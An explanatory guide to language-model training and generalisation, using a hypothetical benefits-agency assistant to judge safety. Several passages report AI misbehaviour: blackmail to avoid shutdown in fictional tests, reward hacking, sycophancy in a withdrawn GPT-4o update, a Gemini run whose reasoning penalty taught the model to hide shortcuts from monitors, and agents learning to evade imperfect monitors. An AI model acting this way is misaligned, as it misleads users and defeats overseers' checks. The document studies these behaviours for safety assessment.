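# Understanding how AI models are trained and generalise, as a basis for judging their safety

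## How a model is trained and what it means to generalise

A language model is a computer program, used in chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of office tools, that takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time. Engineers train it by running a very large amount of data through an adjustable mathematical function and changing the function little by little until its outputs do well on a measure they have chosen. People then use the model in situations that nobody tested beforehand. A safety judgement, which is a reasoned conclusion about whether a model's likely failures are acceptable for a given use, therefore depends on inferring from the model's training how it will behave in those situations.

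In a hypothetical case, a public agency that pays housing and disability benefits must decide whether to approve an assistant that answers claimants' questions. The supplier took another company's general-purpose language model and trained it further on 20,000 past questions with answers written by caseworkers. It then trained the model again to earn high satisfaction scores, from one to five, from people who used it in a trial. Caseworkers tested the finished assistant on another 2,000 questions from the same archive, which the supplier had kept out of training, and judged 95% of its answers correct. The agency has to decide how far that figure will hold for next year's claimants.

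### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable function is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which are the values that training can change. The largest model in *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually well documented open release from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output is too.

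Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Training needs a single number for how good those probabilities were, and this number is the loss: it measures how far the outputs are from the ones the developers want, and training tries to make it small. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next:

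loss = −ln(*p*)

Suppose the text reads "The claimant must report any change of" and the next word is "address". A model that gives "address" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. When the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, perplexity falls from 4 to 2, as if the model had gone from choosing among four equally likely words to choosing between two.

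Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The procedure moves every parameter against its entry:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

Suppose the example has only four candidate words, each with a score of zero. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total, so each word starts at 0.25. For this loss, the gradient for a wrong word's score is its probability, 0.25, and the gradient for the right word's score is its probability minus one, or −0.75. A step of size 1.1 therefore raises the score of the right word, "address", by about 0.82 and lowers the other three by about 0.27 each. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives "address" 0.5, and the loss is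 0.69. In a real network, the scores depend on billions of parameters, so the correction must pass back through all the layers. The steps are also far smaller, and each uses the average gradient over a large batch of text.

### The stages of training

A current language model goes through several rounds of training that differ in what the developers measure and what data they use. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat every round as a choice of a loss and a distribution of examples. The training distribution is the range of situations a model meets in training and how often each occurs. This description also covers rounds that use a reward, a score to be maximised, because maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative.

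| Stage | What lowers the loss or raises the reward | Training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A high probability for the token that really came next | A huge, general collection of text |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | A high probability for each token of the demonstrated answer | A smaller set of prompts with chosen answers |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | A high score from a second model, which imitates people's preferences | Chosen prompts, with answers that the model itself generates |
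| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A pass from an automatic check | Tasks with verifiable results, with attempts that the model itself generates |

**Pretraining** is normally the largest stage. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. This took about 45 days, first on 512 specialised chips and then on 1,024. Two shorter phases followed, one on better and more specialised text and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* demonstrates this by giving a base model and the assistant made from it the same prompt, in which someone says they feel overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model just continues the text, because that is all it was trained to do.

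Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI both published their loss trends in late 2026. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. An agency that knew the pretraining loss of its supplier's general model would have a rough idea of how well the model grasps text, but no idea of how it would behave.

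**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When those examples are demonstrations, each pairs a prompt with a good response. The loss is the same as before, but it now applies to the tokens of the response, given the prompt (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The sets are tiny compared with the pretraining data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which works with the previous generation of Olmo models, counts about 939,000 prompts in their published fine-tuning set. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds. In the benefits case, the 20,000 caseworker answers would give the assistant the form and tone of a caseworker's reply. They would also push it towards repeating any mistakes and out-of-date rules in the archive, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces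 the archive exactly.

Developers usually use **reinforcement learning from human preferences** to train qualities that demonstrations capture poorly, such as politeness, tone and harmlessness. These are hard to pin down as one correct answer for a model to copy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Its usual loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability it gives to the person's actual choice. If it scores the two answers equally, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

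In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no reward model.

Either way, the reward stands in for what the developers want, and it reflects any faults in the judgements people supplied. Human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a report on safeguards for policymakers. The invented supplier used a cruder version of the method, with single satisfaction scores in place of comparisons. A claimant who is wrongly told that she qualifies for a payment may well give a score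 of five. Flawed feedback like this allows reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way the developers did not intend.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the rule compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming task it runs tests on the code. No one has to rate the answers, so the model can make a very large number of attempts. If it solves a problem in two of eight attempts, training makes whatever it did in those two more likely. If all eight fail, they get the same score, so training cannot favour any of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.

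Here the reward is only as reliable as the check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a program that passes every supplied test but still has a bug on an untested input. A supplier could check the assistant's payment calculations against the agency's own calculator, but it has no comparable rule for deciding whether the assistant should have told somebody to appeal.

The order and size of the stages vary. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers who train models on checkable tasks often skip preference training. For the original 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* reasoning model, everything after the base model took about nine days, compared with 47 for the base model. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, using about 12% as many chip-days as the main pretraining run. By contrast, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training its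 coding model used more computing power than pretraining the base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Even a thorough description of the pretraining data may therefore leave out much of what shaped a recent model.

Reinforcement learning also changes what an outsider can inspect. Pretraining and fine-tuning fit the model to a fixed, external dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains. The agency could ask for the 20,000 caseworker answers and read a sample. The last stage has no equivalent file. The supplier chose the scoring system and recruited the trial users, but the model generated the answers they scored, and those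 answers changed during training. To learn what that stage reinforced, the agency would need the scored transcripts from the training run.

### What an average leaves out

Because the loss is an average over the training distribution, common situations dominate it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide, empty road there are many acceptable paths, and a model can lower its loss by predicting slightly more accurately which one the human took. Obstacles are so rare in the data that a model can assign equal probability to hitting one and going round it with only a small increase in its average loss. A model can therefore have a lower loss than another and still be catastrophically worse at driving.

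The same arithmetic applies to benefits questions. Suppose there are two versions of the assistant, and one question in a thousand in the training set concerns an imminent eviction. Version A gives the right answer a probability of 0.61 on routine questions and 0.05 on evictions. Version B gives it 0.59 and 0.37. The average loss is 0.497 for A and 0.528 for B, so training favours A, which is slightly better at routine questions but close to useless for someone about to lose their home. The optimisation has worked correctly, but the training data gives too little weight to evictions, and more training on the same data would not fix that.

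### Why engineers do not write the behaviour

An ordinary benefits calculator follows rules that a programmer typed. If it wrongly refuses a claim, an auditor can find the line with the wrong threshold and correct it. A language model has no such line. Engineers write the code that defines the network and runs the training, and they select the data, but the finished model's behaviour comes from the parameter values that gradient descent arrived at. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

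Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and priorities it intends for its models, and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith warn in the document that the model's behaviour might not always reflect it. The text influences the model through training, as data and as a standard for judging outputs, rather than running like a program. According to Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, most current methods for making models behave well are indirect in this way. They alter the data, the data alters the structure that forms inside the network, and that structure produces the behaviour. The paper compares the work to industrial chemistry, with the important difference that developers can predict the loss they will reach from the ingredients and conditions, but not exactly what properties the product will have.

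A supplier may add conventional software to a model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs or a tool that looks up current payment rates. The agency can review much of this as it would any other software, but it has to judge the model itself from its training and from tests.

### Two senses of generalisation

Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The word refers to two quite different achievements, and treating them as one causes much confusion about safety.

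A model generalises within its training distribution when it does well on new examples of the same kind. The supplier measured this with its 2,000 held-back questions. If those questions were a random sample of the archive, ordinary statistics put the assistant's accuracy on that kind of question within about one percentage point of 95%. Learning theory has general results of this sort, called "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which relate performance on sampled examples to expected performance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that both are always measured under the same loss and the same distribution.

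A model generalises beyond its training distribution when it does well in new kinds of situation. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua repeat an old example of a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, so it could get an excellent score on a properly run test and still miss a cow standing on sand.

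Success within the distribution cannot establish success beyond it, because the average loss gives no weight to situations outside the distribution. Two models can have the same loss, and the same score on any number of held-back examples, yet behave completely differently elsewhere. Suppose that every question in the agency's archive dates from years when claimants could have savings of up to 10,000. One assistant has learned that the limit is 10,000. Another has learned to take the limit from the official guidance that comes with each question. Both answer every archive question about savings correctly, but their answers will differ once the limit changes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out more generally that networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in essentially different ways, which is known as underspecification. They conclude that standard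 testing cannot adequately assure the safety of widely used general systems.

Anthropic ran into the problem with its own models. In a set of fictional tests, several companies' models were given a task and access to software tools, and they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure in the Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, which was no longer enough once the models could act through tools as well as chat with people.

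To reduce the misbehaviour, the team generated scenarios similar in structure to the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%. About 3 million tokens of less similar data worked as well as some 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In this smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to misbehave. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

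So training can carry over to new kinds of situation, sometimes to a degree that surprises developers. But a developer cannot tell whether this has happened from a test that resembles the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment on Sonnet 4, because the two released models also differ in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if training had fixed the tested behaviour and left much of the wider tendency in place.

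For the agency, the 95% is good evidence about next year's questions to the extent that they resemble those in the archive. Many will, such as how to report a new address, when a payment arrives, or which form to use. Others will differ, because rules change in the spring and people who used to telephone will start to type, putting four problems into one message where the archive has one. A woman who has just left a violent partner and has no fixed address may belong to a group that never used the old web form, in which case none of the 2,000 test questions came from anyone in her position.

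## Finding out what the training rewarded

Caseworkers judged 95% of the benefits assistant's test answers correct, but its last round of training rewarded it for satisfying users, who can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Someone who knows this when judging the model's safety can predict a failure mode, a specific way a model can go wrong, before anyone has seen an example. The first step is to ask, for each stage of training, what the developers scored, in which situations, who or what set the standard, and which bad behaviour would have scored well.

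Asking which bad behaviour would have scored well is a search for openings for reward hacking. Any gap between what the developers scored and what they wanted is a possible opening. For the benefits assistant, the answers look like this:

| Stage | What scored well | Situations | Who or what set the standard | Bad behaviour that would score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the general model | Predicting the next token | A huge collection of text | Whoever wrote the text | Repeating a common mistake about benefits |
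| Later training of the general model | Unknown to the agency | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning by the supplier | Matching the archived answer | 20,000 past questions | Caseworkers | Repeating an out-of-date rule |
| Reinforcement learning by the supplier | A high satisfaction score | Questions from the trial | The users who asked them | A wrong answer that users like |

The newsletter Interconnects argues that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, though it also calls the question understudied. In the supplier's trial, people rated the answers to their own prompts.

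Fine-tuning examples often come from another model, called the teacher, and the choice of teacher also matters. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It showed some odd behaviours, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both of these largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the behaviours, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. This was an informal research update, and the researchers still do not know which features of the data transmit the behaviours. Even so, anyone judging a model's safety who finds nothing wrong in a sample of its fine-tuning examples should ask which model wrote them.

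### Where to find the answers

The obvious place to start is the system card (also called a model card or safety report), a developer's report on a model's training, tests and risks. Its description of training is often too general to answer the questions of someone judging the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "vetted instruction tuning data", human preference data and tool-use data, and mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use problem-solving and theorem-proving data. A reader can tell from this that human preferences helped shape the model, but not whose preferences they were, what instructions those people had, or how much their choices counted.

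Useful facts about rewards may appear far from the heading "training". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training in about one page near the front. Its assessment of cheating and "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking, starts on page 92, and its account of a penalty that went wrong comes later. Searching the whole document for words such as "reward", "grader" and "preference" can help find such passages. Some developers also publish separate risk reports. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), for example, has a section on reward hacking and what the training methods suggest about the model.

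The EU AI Act requires developers to document something very close to what the training rewarded. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points to Annexes IV and XI, which set out the technical documentation for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Both annexes cover what the developer designed the system or model to optimise. Developers of general-purpose models must give this documentation to regulators who request it but do not have to publish it, so an agency buying an assistant cannot count on seeing it.

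Belfield also proposes eight kinds of information that companies could share before a large training run, including the expected computing power, a description of the pretraining data and the security measures. None of the eight covers the rewards used after pretraining, so someone judging a model's safety from the full list would still not know what the later stages had reinforced. The proposal dates from a time when pretraining got most of the attention.

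*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Many of the indicators had changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

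For judging a model's safety, the reports behind these scores can be more useful than the scores themselves. The index has indicators for the main sources of each kind of data and for the instructions given to the people who produced it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which have since had successors, so in late 2026 the reports are better evidence of a company's habits than of how it trained its current model.

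Models with downloadable weights are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions outside those sixteen, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

According to Belfield, companies withhold this information because they regard their datasets as a commercial advantage and worry that details of timing and computing power would help competitors. Critics have alleged that some also want to avoid revealing copyrighted material that could be used against them in court. Belfield suggests giving the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as governments. This could help a regulator, but would do little for a benefits agency unless the regulator passed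 on its conclusions.

The agency has more influence over its own supplier. Before signing a contract, it can ask for the instructions given to trial users, the formula that turned their scores into a reward, and a sample of the scored transcripts. It should ask in particular what score the assistant received when it declined to answer and passed the question to a caseworker.

### An assistant that earns more by guessing

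Suppose the supplier's formula gave 1 for an answer the user approved of and 0 for anything else, including a referral to a caseworker. In the trial, 80% of the questions were easy and 20% were hard. Users approved of every correct answer.

Assistant A answers the easy questions correctly and refers all the hard ones. Its average reward is:

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

Assistant B also answers the easy questions correctly, but it answers the hard ones too. It gets 30% of those right, and users approve of 90% of its wrong answers, because the answers are fluent and the users do not know the rules. Its average reward is:

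0.80 + (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.80 + 0.06 + 0.126 = 0.986

Training on this reward favours B, although a caseworker would much prefer A. B misleads 14% of all users (0.20 × 0.70), and nine in ten of those misled are happy with what they were told, so complaints would not show how common the problem is.

The users' approval of wrong answers explains only part of the problem. If they had recognised every wrong answer, B would still have earned 0.86, more than A's 0.80. The formula doesn't penalise wrong answers, so guessing earns more on average than referring whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The same incentive contributes to fabricated answers in general-purpose models.

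The supplier could raise the score for a referral. B's guess on a hard question scores 0.93 on average (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90), so training would favour referring these questions if a referral scored more than that, say 0.94. But if users also approve of nine in ten wrong answers to other questions, an answer with only a 60% chance of being right scores 0.96 on average, and training would still favour giving it.

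Alternatively, the supplier could subtract points for wrong answers. If users remain the only judges, they will notice one wrong answer in ten, so the penalty for each one noticed would have to exceed 13 points before guessing on hard questions lowered the expected score. If caseworkers scored the answers and caught every error, a one-point penalty would be enough, because a guess would then score 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average. Better scorers and a penalty therefore work much better together than separately.

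Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies similar reasoning to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In the training Baum analyses, an agent earns a reward for completing its task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays whenever:

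extra reward from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

If breaking the rule earns one extra point and being caught loses ten, breaking it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Baum points out that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, so a penalty large enough at the start of training may be too small by the end. More training can then make the system less safe. This analysis shows what the reward favours, not that every model trained this way will break the rules.

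### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

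OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer gets 0.92 and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up 60%, the frank answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.78. The developers have changed only the weights, but somewhere between 20% and 60% training starts to favour the flattering answer. OpenAI's account does not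 give the real weights, so an outsider cannot tell how close the earlier version was to that point.

The update passed its tests partly because some of them shared the reward's weakness. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures. The company's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

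Anyone examining the training in advance would have noticed that users were rating answers to their own questions and that flattery would score well, but nobody could have worked out from this how flattering the model would become. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and still misjudged the update. Its explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

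OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to block launches over such problems even when the A/B tests look good. Sycophancy remains an issue across the industry, and its frequency varies greatly by subject. According to Anthropic figures that Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

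For the benefits agency, the supplier's satisfaction scores have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B tests. The model was trained to raise those scores, so high scores are poor evidence that the training went well. The caseworkers' marks are better evidence because they were not part of the reward.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this method has proved effective, but warn that some kinds of training could make it less so.

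*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the penalty was working.

The model kept taking shortcuts. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones went from about 11 to about 46.

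Google's team also looked at a comparable run from after the reasoning stopped being visible in this way. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and the 26% refers to signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases.

Baum's inequality explains the result. If the scorer detects a shortcut partly by reading about it in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Not mentioning it is often easier, and the model keeps the reward for the task. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

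Because of this case, the judge's list also includes whether any part of the reward depended on the written reasoning, deliberately or by mistake. If it did, clean reasoning transcripts are weak evidence of good behaviour. Outsiders often cannot check this. When OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, TNW (2026) reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Researchers were still arguing about why in September.

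### When a flaw in the reward goes unused

Someone judging a model's safety who knows the reward can tell which behaviour training would favour if the model tried it. Whether the model will behave that way depends on several other things.

Whether a model learns a bad behaviour depends partly on whether it ever tries that behaviour during training, since reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. Suppose a particular trick appears by chance once in a million attempts. A training run with 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never producing it, whereas a run with ten million would produce it about ten times on average. A flaw that did no harm in a small trial can therefore matter when the developer scales up the same training.

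A model also finds a trick more easily if it already knows about it. In an experiment at Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through specially written documents or its prompt, and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to use the hacks, and then began to misbehave well beyond coding. Because the team had supplied the knowledge, the experiment cannot show how often a model would discover the hacks unaided.

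Assistant B did not have to discover its trick, because any language model can produce a plausible answer to a question about housing benefit, and it will do so thousands of times in a trial. The agency should take this flaw much more seriously than one that a model could exploit only through an elaborate and unlikely sequence of steps.

Another is how the model reacts to its circumstances. *Why do models task game* investigates why several models exploit loopholes in their tasks. How likely one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, was to do this depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it could get points for partial success. A model like this might behave well in a closely supervised trial and worse in ordinary use. Baum raises the related concern that a model able to tell safety training from task training could learn to respect safety rules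 only during safety training.

Training a model with rewards does not necessarily make reward its goal. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and OpenAI tested this by taking versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and training each one on invented documents. The documents described what the model's grader liked and what some other authority, such as users or the law, liked. The researchers then measured whom the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the reward-seeking effect. This is a single replication, carried out during a training course, and other models may differ. Olmo 3 could also exploit a faulty check without trying to please graders in general, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit without giving the model any wider aim.

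*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report which found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. Such reward hacking is difficult to measure because human inspectors and AI graders both miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a computer can automatically detect when a model uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, though a model may treat others differently.

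Researchers cannot yet calculate from a description of the training how common a behaviour will become. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and notes that work on the subject currently relies mainly on qualitative arguments. The framework requires data from the training itself, so it is more useful to developers than to their customers.

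The agency knows that the reward favoured guessing on hard questions, so a simpler option is to check whether the assistant learned to guess. Caseworkers could pick 200 hard questions from the trial and mark the assistant's replies without looking at the users' scores. An assistant like A would have referred all 200 to a caseworker. One like B would have answered them all and got about 140 wrong, and users would have been satisfied with about 126 of those wrong answers.

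## Predicting behaviour in situations the training did not settle

Suppose the supplier repairs its reward so that caseworkers score every answer in the trial, catch every error and subtract a point for each one. The reward now matches what the agency wants on every question in the trial, but it does not determine how the assistant will answer a question unlike any of them. The assistant that memorised the old savings limit still gets the same score as the one that reads the limit from the official guidance.

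Such underspecification is widespread. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found it in systems ranging from image recognition to hospital records. One of their simplest examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers. At the start, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at a daily rate of:

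β − 1/D

Case counts from the early weeks determine this rate and almost nothing else. If the rate is 0.2, both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 fit the counts. But 30% of the population would be infected at the peak if the infectious period were ten days, and only 6% if it were two and a half days. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting guess. A forecaster who wants to know the peak needs other evidence, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

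### Equal scores, different models

A neural network has millions or billions of unknowns instead of two. To see how much training leaves undetermined, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

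The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness in a model. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large as before. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on degraded ones. The spread between the copies is evidence of underspecification, because neither the data nor the settings had determined how well any particular copy would perform. The lower average shows only that pixelated pictures are hard for this kind of network.

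The same pattern appeared in a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Fifteen versions of the model had similar scores on ordinary records. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, to see whether the versions relied on hospital routine as well as on the patients' condition. Performance got worse and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times from each other.

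Some failures in new situations come from a cue that is predictive in the training data, rather than from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for that data had to use it, and retraining with a different random seed would not have helped. When a task is underspecified, however, an equally accurate model without the fault may exist. For example, in a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test as one trained with them.

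The language models in these experiments were small by today's standards. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. That is somewhat reassuring about large models, but the study compared next-word probabilities, which are weak evidence of how similarly two models would behave in a stress test. Convergence was also slower and less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

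### Shortcuts

The cow detector that relies on grass has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The same fault can lead a network to label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

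Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the stars were bigger), or by position. Testing the network on new pictures made in the same way would not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it had been using position.

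A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training data favoured it, so the network's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. Inductive bias is everything in a network's design and training procedure that makes it learn one rule that fits the data instead of another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

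Later and much larger models still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that handle both pictures and text on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered the models' overall performance.

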